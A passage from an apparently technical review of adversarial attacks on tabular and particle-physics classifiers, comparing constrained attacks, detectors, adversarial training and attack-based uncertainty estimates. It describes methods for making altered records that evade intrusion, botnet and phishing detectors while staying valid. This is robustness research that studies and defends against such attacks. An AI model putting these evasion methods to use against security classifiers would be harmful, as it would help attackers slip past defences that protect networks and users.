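| $a$ is one of $v_1, \dots, v_k$ | distance from $a$ to the nearest $v_i$ |
| Two rules must both hold | sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | the smaller of their penalties |

One of their rules for loans gives the monthly payment $I$ on an amount $A$, borrowed for $T$ months at a monthly interest rate $R$:

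$$I = A\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the monthly payment is 332.14. If an attack lowers the payment to 300 and leaves the other features unchanged, the penalty is 32.14.

The gradient attack C-PGD is a version of PGD that maximises the classifier's loss minus the sum of the penalties for breaking rules. It will still break a rule if this raises the loss by more than the penalty, so penalties alone don't guarantee valid records. C-PGD also drops the penalties that are hard to optimise and relies on a repair step for those rules.

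The second attack, MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of the original record, which already satisfies the rules, then repeatedly mixes and mutates them. It keeps the versions that do best on three goals: a low score for the original class, a small distance from the original record, and a low total penalty. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it also works on random forests.

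The next table shows results for neural networks on two datasets, one of loan applications and one of network traffic from computers hijacked by malware (a botnet). The traffic dataset comes with 360 rules that relate its features.

| Attack | Loans: fooled | Loans: fooled and valid | Botnet: fooled | Botnet: fooled and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver that restores the rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
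| C-PGD | 22.0% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 0% |
| MOEVA | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

PGD fooled the botnet classifier every time, but none of the records it produced were valid. When the solver could repair a record to satisfy the rules, the repaired record no longer fooled the classifier.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced CAPGD, an improved version of the gradient attack. CAPGD halves its step size when the loss stops rising and carries some of each step over into the next. It also starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. After every step, it recalculates any feature that a rule defines by a formula. In the loan example, it would reset the payment to 332.14, so the attack could lower the payment only by changing the amount, the rate or the term. For example, extending the term to 60 months gives a valid payment of 222.44.

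They measured robust accuracy, the share of records still classified correctly after the attack, and counted invalid records as failed attacks. On the loan data, CAPGD reduced one network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%. On the botnet data, it had no effect on any of the five networks.

MOEVA succeeds more often in such cases but is slow. The combined attack, CAA, therefore runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. CAA lowered robust accuracy at least as much as any other attack in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, and it was up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone.

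The result can depend heavily on how long the attack searches. On the botnet data, one network had a robust accuracy of 94% after CAA with its default 100 search iterations, but this fell to zero with 1,000 iterations. Two other networks remained robust after the longer search.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) applied CAA to TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These transformers are pretrained on synthetic tables and classify new records from labelled examples, without further training. On the loan data, robust accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model. The other four specialised networks ended up between 0% and 7.9% on loans in the 2024 experiments, so the foundation models don't seem unusually fragile.

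### Rules mined from data

CAPGD and MOEVA need hand-written rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts rules from the training data as denial constraints. A denial constraint lists conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records. For example, no person may have a higher income than another but pay less tax. If a stored record has an income of 40,000 and a tax of 8,000, anyone with a higher income must pay at least 8,000.

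The attack has three stages:

1. A mining algorithm finds denial constraints that hold for nearly all of the training data, tolerating violations of up to 1%. The attack keeps the highest-ranked ones.
2. A version of PGD alters the record. It scales its steps to each feature's range, rounds whole numbers and switches between valid categories. An optional extension repeatedly freezes the feature that contributes least, so that few features change.
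3. If the result breaks a mined rule, a logic solver called Z3 looks for new values that satisfy all the rules. The attack lets the solver change as few features as possible, which helps to keep the record misclassified.

In the published experiments, the mined rules compare only values of the same feature in two records, so they can't require a total to equal the sum of its parts. Suppose a stored record has parts of 10 and 20 and a total of 30. A mined rule can forbid another record from having a total above 30 if its parts are no larger than 10 and 20. A record with parts of 5 and 5 and a total of 30 still passes, although its total should be 10.

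To test the rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues took records from a bank's marketing data and changed them to break relations known to be true. One such relation is that a client the bank had never contacted before can't have a known outcome from an earlier campaign. They measured how many of the broken records the mined rules caught, and how many real records the rules accepted.

| Number of mined rules | Real records accepted | Broken records caught |
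|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the set of 5,000 rules as the best compromise. It rejects about one in eight real records. It also misses a quarter of the broken records, so a record can obey the mined rules and still be impossible.

The researchers also tested CaFA on 11 real phishing websites. CaFA produced a list of feature changes for each site, and they tried to edit the address and the page's code to match. The best versions of the attack evaded the detector on about 55% of the sites, but using the mined rules worked no better than only limiting the number of changed features. The rules had missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues still chose CaFA for the tabular data tests in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) because it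 keeps inputs valid. Djilani and colleagues decided against it because the mining step can't handle the large number of constraints in their datasets.

### Learned models of the data

A generative model can learn dependencies that nobody has written down as rules. Most learning-based attacks in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues use generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a standard GAN, one network generates records and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first towards realistic output. Attacks adapt this training so that the generated records also fool the classifier, and they typically leave unchanged the features that a malicious connection needs to work. The review cites a direct comparison in which most GAN-based attacks did worse than the best gradient and search attacks.

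Diffusion models offer another way. They learn to remove noise from real data, so a denoising step tends to move an altered record back towards regions where real records lie. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate PGD steps with denoising steps in a method called CARDIFF. After each denoising step, which produces a record $x'_{t-1}$, they make a correction:

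$$x_{t-1} = x'_{t-1} - \gamma_t\,\frac{\nabla\Phi(x'_{t-1})}{\|\nabla\Phi(x'_{t-1})\|}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the sum of the squared rule violations and $\gamma_t$ is the size of the correction. The results below are for loan data with six relations between features.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average violation $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
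| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF had by far the lowest average violation, though CAPGD fooled the classifier more often. The average doesn't show how many records were valid, because a few large violations can dominate a sum of squares. The accuracy figures also seem to count invalid records as successful attacks. PGD, which ignores the rules, lowered the accuracy to 46.6% here, but in the 2021 experiment none of the loan records it altered were valid.

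Even a perfect generative model wouldn't preserve the dataset's statistics if the attack used it only to judge records one at a time. For example, an attack could give every applicant a similar, very common income. Each record might look realistic, but the income histogram would collapse into a narrow peak.

### Valid records with the wrong statistics, and the reverse

Suppose a bank records each applicant's mortgage, card debt and total debt, in thousands. An attack halves every card debt and recalculates the total.

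| Applicant | Mortgage | Card debt before | Total before | Card debt after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 5 | 105 |
| 2 | 150 | 20 | 170 | 10 | 160 |
| 3 | 200 | 30 | 230 | 15 | 215 |
| 4 | 250 | 40 | 290 | 20 | 270 |

Every altered record is valid, and the correlation matrix is unchanged because all the correlations are 1 before and after the attack. But the average card debt has fallen from 25 to 12.5, and the $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ for card debt is 0.59 if each value has its own bin, so comparing the histograms would reveal the attack.

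The second dataset contains card payments, each with a foreign-transaction flag that should be "yes" exactly when the shop is outside the country where the card was issued. An attack reverses every flag.

| Payment | Card issued in | Shop in | Flag before | Flag after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | France | no | yes |
| 2 | France | Spain | yes | no |
| 3 | Spain | France | yes | no |
| 4 | Spain | Spain | no | yes |

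Both versions contain two flags of each kind, and no two columns are correlated in either, so $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and $\Delta_F$ are 0. Yet every altered record is impossible, as in the earlier example with three signs.

The second example wouldn't work with a sum. If a total $T$ always equals $M + C$, the difference $T - M - C$ has a mean and a variance of 0. Its variance is

$$\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_M^2 + \sigma_C^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(T,M) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(T,C) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(M,C)$$

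which depends only on the standard deviations and correlations. An attack that preserves these and the means exactly must therefore keep the sum correct in every record.

But this protection is fragile. Suppose $M$ and $C$ are independent with a standard deviation of 1, so that each has a correlation of 0.707 with the total. If an attack lowers both correlations to 0.697 and changes nothing else in the formula, the total typically misses the sum by 0.24. The change of 0.01 would be hard to see in a plot of the correlation matrix, but comparing the total with the sum of the two columns would expose the attack. Even preserving correlations exactly doesn't protect non-linear rules, such as the loan payment formula or the ratio of two momenta in the Higgs dataset.

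### One change for every record

Universal perturbations show how far valid records can depart from the original distribution. Such an attack adds the same vector $\delta$ to every record, which shifts the entire histogram of each feature it changes by that feature's entry in $\delta$. Correlations within the altered group stay exactly the same, because adding a constant to a column doesn't affect them.

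*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack of this kind called CAPX. It searches for a small $\delta$ that makes the classifier wrong on a set of training records without breaking the rules. It gives each rule and record a separate penalty weight, and periodically raises the weight wherever a violation remains. CAPGD adds up the penalties with equal weight.

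The table compares CAPX with UAP, which ignores the rules, and ConAML, which handles only linear ones. It shows the share of 3,000 new records that were both misclassified and valid.

| Data | CAPX | ConAML | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Network intrusion | 58.3% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Traffic from medical devices | 75.4% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Water treatment plant | 49.6% | 10.7% | 0% |
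| Water distribution plant | 12.2% | 1.1% | 0% |

The low rate on loans may be due to rules such as the payment formula. A single shift can't satisfy that formula for loans of different sizes and terms unless it leaves all four quantities unchanged.

The validity check for the two water plants is weak. Nishad and colleagues had no written rules for the plants, so they looked for a vector $c$ whose product $c^{\top}x$ is close to zero for normal records. They count an altered record as valid if this product is at most one standard deviation above its normal average. As written, the rule has no lower limit, so a record with a strongly negative product would pass even though it breaks the relation as badly as one with an equally large positive product.

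### Feature distributions with and without rules

A test on network traffic shows the same gap between valid records and preserved distributions. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a network intrusion classifier made of decision trees. They used 1,000 records with four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. One of their attacks, HopSkipJump, was designed for images and needs only the classifier's predictions. They ran it with and without rules.

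Without rules, the attack changed 81.8% of the predictions but produced invalid records. Each connection state has its own column in the data, and a valid record has a 1 in one of these columns and a 0 in the others. After the attack, these columns contained values of up to 247,739.

When rules required byte counts to be whole numbers and allowed only one protocol and one connection state per record, the attack changed 42.9% of the predictions. All the altered records followed the rules, but the distribution of connection states still changed, and states absent from the original sample appeared.

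The most common state, a reset connection, accounted for 371 of the 1,000 original records and 257 of the successfully altered ones. If there were about 429 successfully altered records, as the success rate implies, the share of resets rose from 37% to about 60%. Part of that increase could reflect which records were easiest to alter.

The rules also didn't link the protocol to the state, so an altered record could combine UDP with a reset, which is a feature of TCP connections.

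Following rules doesn't necessarily make an attack weaker. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, changed 89.2% of the predictions, more than HopSkipJump did without any rules. It keeps numerical values within ranges based on the data and replaces categories with combinations that appear in the data. But A2PM can use a combination that appears only once, so it can turn a rare combination into a common one.

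### Attacks on images

Image attacks have also used statistical limits, to make large changes look natural. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) limits changes to neuron activations inside a network instead of changes to pixels. The limit for each neuron depends on the usual distribution of its activations. For example, if a neuron's activation is at the 60th percentile for a given image, the attack might allow it to move between the 50th and the 70th. Pixels can change considerably as long as the activations stay close to their original percentiles, though the limit still applies to each input separately.

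*Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (2023), by Hou, Guo and colleagues, comes closer to a dataset-level constraint. Their attack adds blur, noise and exposure changes that are chosen to make fake images statistically closer to natural ones. Many detectors rely on the statistical difference between the two, so reducing it is itself a way to fool them.

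## Detecting the attacks and training against them

Researchers have tried two defences against distribution-constrained attacks. An adversarial detector is a second classifier that learns to tell altered inputs from unaltered ones, so that an analyst can discard the altered ones. Adversarial training adds altered inputs, labelled with their true classes, to the original classifier's training data. Both defences worked well against CONSERVAttack, but only in tests where the attack was not designed to get around the defence.

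### Why a second classifier can succeed where histograms fail

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, explain how to use a classifier to test whether two datasets come from the same joint distribution. The tester mixes equal numbers of rows from each dataset, labels each row with its origin, trains a classifier on part of the mixture, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the origin is unpredictable and the accuracy stays near 50%. With $n$ test rows, the standard error of that accuracy is $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or half a percentage point for 10,000 rows, so an accuracy of 52% would be strong evidence of a difference.

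The classifier receives whole rows, so it can use any dependency among the features. In the four-event toy example, an event with a momentum of 40 has an energy of 90 in dataset B and 30 in dataset C. A classifier that takes both values can separate the datasets perfectly, although their histograms and correlations are identical. *Fitting a Deep Generative Hadronization Model* (2023) gives a physics example using two versions of a simulation of how quarks and gluons form composite particles. A network with all the inputs told the two versions apart with an AUC of 0.77 and had far more information than any single observable provides.

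The best possible accuracy for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any set of rows. If an attack leaves the joint distribution unchanged, TV is 0 and no detector can beat a coin toss. This is the case when an attack merely exchanges whole rows.

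A detector's success can depend on which rows it compares. In the earlier example with three signs, the attack turns every class A row into a class B row and vice versa. Within class A, a detector that multiplies the signs catches every altered row. In the pooled data, all eight combinations of signs are equally common before and after the attack, so detection is impossible.

Within a class, any loss of accuracy makes some detection possible. If a classifier correctly identifies 90% of the original class A events but only 70% of the altered ones, the total variation distance between the two sets is at least 0.2. The classifier could itself detect altered events by flagging class A events that it assigns to class B, but this requires knowing the true classes, which are unknown in measured data.

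A trained detector can also miss real differences. *L2LFlows* (2023), which uses such classifiers to check simulated particle showers, treats the measured AUC as only a lower bound on the AUC of the best possible classifier.

### Fooling networks that the attack never used

To test their defences, Bechtle and colleagues trained several networks with the same architecture and settings but different random starting weights. They ran CONSERVAttack on each network, then tested every network on the altered events from all the runs. They call this a grey-box attack because the attacker knows the architecture and the data but not the weights of the network under test. This setup suits their purpose because a simulation error can't depend on the weights of a network trained later. They also found it very hard to make a network robust against attacks that use its own gradients.

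The altered events fooled the undefended Higgs networks about 70% of the time, an average that includes the events made on the tested network. If there were ten sets and a network's own set fooled it 89% of the time, as in the main experiment, the other nine fooled it about 68% of the time on average.

So most of the attack's success doesn't depend on accidents of a single training run. The networks may share a weakness, or the altered events may now resemble the other class. In the ring example, the background events that fool the classifier lie in the middle of the signal, where any good classifier would call them signal. Transfer between networks can't distinguish between these explanations.

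### Retraining on altered events

For adversarial training, Bechtle and colleagues first trained a network on the full Higgs training set. They then attacked this network by altering the training events, added the altered events to the training data and trained again. They repeated this ten times with new random attack settings each time, keeping all the altered events from earlier rounds.

The grey-box fooling ratio fell from about 0.7 to about 0.2 on average over the ten rounds. Choosing the best round in each run gave a ratio of 0.15.

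The second figure may be too optimistic, so the average of 0.2 is the safer estimate. If the ratios in a run vary randomly around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest of ten will be about 0.15 on average, even if further rounds bring no improvement. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of altered events for choosing the round. If the researchers chose it using the same events as for the final score, the chosen network may have scored well partly because it happened to suit those events.

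A larger limitation of both figures is that every round attacked the original network, so the retrained networks were trained and tested on alterations designed to fool the original. A new attack on a retrained network might succeed far more often. Common forms of adversarial training avoid this problem by attacking the current network throughout training.

A low fooling ratio also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. A network that classifies every event as background has a fooling ratio of 0, because its predictions never change. Bechtle and colleagues warn that adversarial training can reduce performance on unaltered events when the network already has enough data, but they don't report the accuracy of the retrained Higgs networks.

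### Flagging altered events

The detector for the Higgs task has the same architecture as the classifier. Bechtle and colleagues trained it on original events and on altered events that had fooled the classifier. They then gave the detector from each run the altered events from the other runs and removed those it flagged. The share that still fooled the classifier is the corrected fooling ratio, which was between 0.05 and 0.08.

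The published figures for the ring example show how this ratio works. If the detector catches a share $d$ of the fooling events, then

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathcal{F}\,(1 - d)$$

The attack fooled the classifier on 354 of every 1,000 background events. The detector caught 56.8% of altered events. At that rate, it would catch 201 of the 354, leaving 153 and a corrected ratio of 0.153. If the Higgs attack again started from a ratio of 0.7, its detectors caught 89% to 93% of the fooling events.

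The denominator of the corrected ratio still includes the events that the detector removed. Suppose an analyst receives 1,000 altered Higgs events, of which 700 fool the classifier, and the detector removes 650 of those 700. The corrected ratio is 0.05, but the 50 remaining events that fool the classifier make up at least 14% of the events the analyst keeps.

### What the detector might be using

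The feature histograms alone can't explain such a high detection rate. If a feature's $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0.02, the TV between its histograms is at most about 0.028, so a detector that uses only that histogram is right at most 51.4% of the time. Combining 30 independent features with the same shift raises this to about 56%. This assumes the altered events in the detector study matched the original histograms about as well as those in the main experiment.

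Bechtle and colleagues conclude that the detector uses complex, non-linear relationships among features. For the Higgs data, at least, it may instead be detecting simpler errors. The attack can produce fractional numbers of jets and ratios that don't match the momenta, and either error shows that an event was altered. Rounding the counts and recalculating the derived features before training the detector would show how much of its success depends on these errors.

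### The cost of flagging clean events

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. In the ring example, the detector wrongly flagged 21.2% of clean events. It can't do much better with two features, because it can't catch background events that the attack has moved into the signal region without also flagging genuine signal events there.

Bechtle and colleagues' jet results suggest that a strict detector threshold can remove many clean events, although they expect this loss to be negligible in their main studies. When they required a detector score above 0.8 to accept an event as clean, they kept about 80% of clean events. The sensitivity of a search for a rare signal is typically proportional to $S/\sqrt{B}$, where $S$ and $B$ are the numbers of signal and background events. Losing 20% of both reduces sensitivity by 11%, even if none of the data were altered. A looser threshold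 would lose fewer clean events but miss more altered ones.

Bechtle and colleagues didn't test the detectors against attacks optimised to evade them. CONSERVAttack could, for example, include the detector's score in its objective and choose candidates that the detector rates as clean. Detectors have often failed against such attacks, and Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that re-evaluations completely broke many published detectors.

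Simulation errors do not adapt to a detector, so this matters less in physics than in security. But there is no reason to expect an unknown error to leave the same traces as CONSERVAttack. The corrected fooling ratio measures only what remains of this particular attack after detection, and a different kind of error could get past the detector.

### Stricter constraints and smaller samples

Over five runs, Bechtle and colleagues found virtually no difference in the detectors' AUC between attacks that preserved Pearson correlations and attacks that preserved distance correlations. An attack that also preserves the strength of non-linear dependence between pairs of features is therefore not obviously harder to detect.

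However, this comparison used only 2,500 altered training events, and the detector's AUC rose noticeably with more training data in a further test. Two detectors trained on too little data may score alike even if one attack is much easier to detect than the other. The lack of data also explains why the corrected fooling ratios were higher here than in the main Higgs study, even though the initial ratios were lower.

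The attack settings also differed. For the distance-correlation version, the researchers used a minimum change of 0.07 to make the training events and 0.01 to make the test events. For the Pearson version, they used 0.005 for both. The distance-correlation detector was therefore trained on much coarser alterations than it was tested on, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

A smaller difference was that the Pearson detector caught more altered events but also flagged more clean ones. Bechtle and colleagues attribute this to its training data. The Pearson attack fooled the classifier more often, so its detector trained on more altered events, which may have biased it towards flagging doubtful cases.

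### Clean events that several detectors flag

Do detectors flag clean events at random, or do some clean events really look altered? Bechtle and colleagues examined this on the jet task with detectors from ten runs. If every detector flags each clean event independently with probability $p$, the expected number of events flagged by exactly $k$ of the ten is

$$E_k = N\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

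where $N$ is the number of clean events. They took $p$ from the average error rate and compared the observed counts with this expectation. Significantly more events than expected had been flagged two, three or four times. They conclude that the detectors consistently mistake some clean events for altered ones.

The result does show that the errors aren't purely random. But the formula also assumes that every event is equally easy to classify, which is rarely true. The table gives a made-up example with 10,000 clean events and an average error rate of 5%. In the second column of counts, half the events have an error rate of 2% and the other half 8%.

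| Flagged by | Expected if all events have a rate of 5% | Expected if half have 2% and half have 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 detectors | 746 | 816 |
| 3 of 10 detectors | 105 | 176 |
| 4 of 10 detectors | 10 | 26 |

This modest difference in difficulty produces a significant excess of events flagged by two, three or four detectors, as in the study, even though nothing in the example resembles an attack. If some clean events strongly resembled altered ones, most detectors should flag them. The clearest evidence of such a resemblance would therefore be an excess of events flagged by eight, nine or ten detectors, but the paper reports none.

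A more direct test would check whether the original classifier misclassifies the repeatedly flagged events more often than other events. If it doesn't, those events may just be unusual jets.

### Real collisions

Bechtle and colleagues also tested the jet detectors on real collision events with a muon, recorded by the CMS experiment in 2012. The detectors had trained only on simulation. They accepted nearly the same share of real events as of simulated clean events, around 0.8 at the strict thresholds, although results for real events varied more from run to run.

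This is evidence against real events largely resembling CONSERVAttack's output. Bechtle and colleagues infer that such events probably aren't the only reason classifiers often perform worse on real data than on simulation.

The test would easily miss a small share of such events. Suppose a detector accepts 80% of ordinary events but only 10% of altered ones. If 5% of the real events resembled altered ones, the accepted share would fall from 80% to 76.5%, which could be hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. The detectors were also not trained on other kinds of differences between simulation and reality, so a badly simulated feature could harm the classifier without raising the number of flagged events.

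### An attack that the detector did not find

By contrast, Flek and colleagues could not detect the uncertainty-constrained attack in their May 2026 study. They trained a network with the classifier's architecture to tell original top-quark events from their altered versions, but its AUC was 0.495 ± 0.002, no better than guessing. They also report AUCs close to 0.5 on the other two tasks.

Several differences between the attacks could account for this:

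- **The limit on each input.** This is probably the main reason. Momenta change by a few per cent and angles by a few tenths of a per cent at most, while both vary widely between events. Even if an attack raised an exponentially distributed momentum by 2% in every event, the best possible detector using that feature would have an AUC of only 0.505.
- **The histogram penalty.** It discourages one-sided shifts like this one, which leaves even less to detect.
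- **The features.** The 12 features are mostly measured directly and the attack apparently leaves the number of jets unchanged, so there are few ways for an altered event to contradict itself. Many of the Higgs features, by contrast, are calculated from others.
- **The choice of altered events.** Bechtle and colleagues trained their detectors only on events that fooled the classifier. Flek and colleagues used all altered top-quark events, although the attack changed only 2–3% of predictions.

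Running CONSERVAttack with gradually tighter limits on each input, and training a new detector each time, would show how much the first difference matters.

An AUC of 0.495 doesn't prove that the two sets have the same distribution. The attack lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.027, so the total variation distances within signal and background must add up to at least 0.027. The best possible detector must therefore have an AUC of at least 0.507 in at least one of the classes. Unless nearly all the damage came from the background events, the trained detector missed a small but real difference.

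An attack may still be detectable across a whole dataset even if the AUC for single events is low. The 2% increase in momentum is nearly invisible in any one event, but comparing the mean momentum of two large samples would reveal it.

### Retraining against the uncertainty-constrained attack

Flek and colleagues also retrained their three networks on a mix of original and altered events. The table shows signal efficiency at a fixed background rejection. A negative loss means the network did better on altered events than on the originals.

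| | Loss under attack, original network | Loss under attack, retrained network | Efficiency on unaltered events, original network | Efficiency on unaltered events, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0.020 ± 0.005 | −0.010 ± 0.006 | 0.600 ± 0.004 | 0.603 ± 0.005 |
| Graph network | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.004 ± 0.004 | 0.794 ± 0.002 | 0.806 ± 0.003 |
| Transformer | 0.011 ± 0.004 | −0.008 ± 0.004 | 0.490 ± 0.003 | 0.480 ± 0.003 |

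Retraining removed the losses to within the uncertainties, though the transformer became slightly worse on unaltered events. Training only on altered events was less successful, as the transformer still lost 0.014 ± 0.005 under attack.

As in the CONSERVAttack study, the altered test events came from an attack on the original networks, so the results don't show how well the retrained networks would withstand a new attack. If the negative losses are more than chance, they may arise because the attack uses the true class to decide which way to push each event, so the direction of the change contains information about the class. A network trained on such events could learn to use that information, which would help it on these altered events but not on ones with ordinary measurement errors.

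### Defending against redrawn features

The 2025 ECML-PKDD competition had a separate defence task. Participants had to build a network that classifies the same two types of jet as in the attack task, both in clean data and in data altered with RDSA. The score was the average of the accuracies on the clean and altered data.

Stefanopoulos and Voskou won this task by training on 15 million altered jets. They made 100 copies of each of 150,000 jets, resampling five features in half of the copies and ten in the other half, and kept the original class labels. Because each jet appears many times with different features replaced, the network learns not to depend heavily on any one feature. They also randomly dropped input values during training for the same purpose.

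The final model averages the predictions of four small networks. Each network first converts every feature into eight numbers, using one set of weights for all momenta and a separate set for each of the two types of angle. A hidden layer of 256 nodes then combines the results.

The model's accuracy was 0.88 on clean data and about 0.72 on altered data, for a score of 0.80. Second place was 0.02 behind. Stefanopoulos and Voskou estimate that more modern architectures, which the competition's format ruled out, could add 0.02 to 0.03.

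It is unclear how much of the 0.72 comes from the resampled training data. The organisers made the altered jets with a reference network, and RDSA keeps only changes that fool the network it queries. A new network without any defence would probably also classify some of these jets correctly, but the winners do not report such a baseline. They also could not reliably validate their model during development, because the hidden altered data was considerably harder than the examples they had received. They therefore trained on all the available data, including the sets meant for validation and testing, and stopped after a single pass.

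## Using the attacks to estimate uncertainty and to enlarge training sets

The usual systematic uncertainties cover known sources of error, such as the detector's calibration. Two proposed procedures turn an attack into an uncertainty estimate meant to cover unknown sources as well. Another proposal is to use the altered events as extra training data when simulated events are scarce.

### The CONSERVAttack workflow

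The procedure that Bechtle and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on simulated events as usual.
2. Attack it, altering the training, validation and test events.
3. Train a detector to tell the altered events from the originals.
4. Remove the altered events that the detector flags and compute the corrected fooling ratio.
5. Compare this ratio with the known physical uncertainties. Also compare the share of events that the detector flags in real data with the share it flags in simulation.

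If the ratio is no larger than the known uncertainties and the two shares agree, the analysts add no further uncertainty. Otherwise, they look for an overlooked source of error. If they don't find one, they should consider adding an uncertainty for misclassification of unknown origin.

The comparison in step 5 is difficult because a fooling ratio and a physical uncertainty measure different things. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) gives typical figures for the physical uncertainty by testing GN2, a network that identifies jets from bottom quarks (b-jets), on events from several alternative simulation programs. The share of b-jets that GN2 accepts changes by 1–2% between programs, while the share it wrongly accepts changes by up to 10% for jets from charm quarks and up to 4% for jets from lighter quarks and gluons. These are net changes, in which gains and losses cancel,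 whereas a fooling ratio counts every changed prediction, whatever its direction.

An analyst needs the change in signal and background efficiency, which the fooling ratio doesn't provide. Suppose a classifier accepts 600 of 1,000 signal events, and an attack changes 80 predictions, a fooling ratio of 0.08. If 40 events change in each direction, the classifier still accepts 600. If all 80 go from accepted to rejected, it accepts 520, a relative loss of 13%. The relative change can be much larger for background. If a classifier accepts 1% of background events and an attack moves another 5% from rejected to accepted, the fooling ratio would be only 0.05, but the classifier would accept 6%, six times as much background as before.

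The corrected ratio, which was 0.05 to 0.08 on the Higgs task, applies only to an analysis that runs the detector on its events and discards the flagged ones. The detector does not make the classifier itself less vulnerable.

### Fixing the error bounds in advance

In the workflow from the May 2026 study by Flek and colleagues, analysts estimate the uncertainty as the original classifier's loss of signal efficiency or AUC on altered events. They first set a measurement error for each feature, based on the detector's resolution, and don't adjust it afterwards to make the attack stronger. They then run the uncertainty-constrained attack and check that the histograms and Pearson correlations of the original and altered events agree within statistical uncertainty. As a further check, a second network trained to recognise altered events should have an AUC compatible with 0.5.

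Flek and colleagues call this loss an envelope within the assumed uncertainty model, meaning the range of results that the permitted variations produce. They state that the loss is not a guaranteed bias in nature, and they expect it to be smaller than the established uncertainties in most applications.

For Flek and colleagues' dense network, signal efficiency fell from 0.600 to 0.580, a relative loss of 3.3%. If the known uncertainties came to 4%, adding this loss in quadrature would raise the total to 5.2%. But the known uncertainties usually include the detector's resolution, and the attack varies features within that resolution, so the sum may count this source of error twice. Flek and colleagues present their estimate as an addition to the conventional uncertainties and don't explain how to avoid the overlap.

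With the errors fixed in advance, the cap of three errors per feature, the weights of the two penalties and the number of steps must also be chosen. All three choices affect the loss, and detector resolution doesn't determine any of them.

A second estimate suggested in the study is how much the network's performance on unaltered events changes after it is retrained on original and altered events together. The results below come from the published efficiencies.

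| | Loss under attack | Change on unaltered events after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0.020 ± 0.005 | +0.003 ± 0.006 |
| Graph network | 0.013 ± 0.003 | +0.012 ± 0.004 |
| Transformer | 0.011 ± 0.004 | −0.010 ± 0.004 |

The two estimates are similar in size for the graph network and the transformer, but for the dense network one is 0.020 and the other is compatible with zero. The first estimate measures how sensitive a fixed network is to altered inputs, and the second measures how much the training data affect the network. The second also includes any benefit from training on twice as many events, which might explain why the graph network improved.

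### Preserving the statistics only in the control region

One version of CONSERVAttack preserves the statistics only in a control region, below a threshold in reconstructed mass. Its fooling ratio was close to 1 above the threshold and nearly 0.8 overall. This implies a ratio in the control region of about 0.6 if half of the events lay above the threshold, or about 0.7 if a third did.

Only the control-region ratio indicates how well the statistical limits protect the classifier. The value near 1 gives almost no information about the network, because an attack without limits can replace all the features of a signal event with those of a typical background event, and even a perfect classifier would then change its output. The overall figure of 0.8 mixes this trivial result with the one from the control region, so it isn't a useful measure of vulnerability either.

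Those limits were also looser than in the main experiment. In the control region, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ was about 0.05, so bins typically gained or lost 14% of their content. If 5,000 altered events were compared with 5,000 independent ones in 200 bins, changes of this size would add 2.5 standard deviations to the chi-square statistic of a single feature. Bechtle and colleagues expect the attack to pass the usual checks in the control region, which is plausible for a check by eye but doubtful for a statistical test.

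The version illustrates a real gap, since agreement below the threshold doesn't guarantee agreement above it. But most simulation errors have causes that affect both regions. If the simulated detector overestimates jet energies by 2%, it does so on both sides of the threshold. An error that nearly vanishes in one region and is arbitrarily large in the other would need an unusual cause. Analysts would probably also notice such an error in the signal region's histograms, although they might mistake it for a discovery.

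Nachman and Shimmin's demon was more realistic in this respect because it applied one learned rule to both signal and background jets, as a flaw in the simulation would. Combining such a shared rule with CONSERVAttack's statistical limits would make the control-region test much easier to interpret.

### Is the fooling ratio an upper bound?

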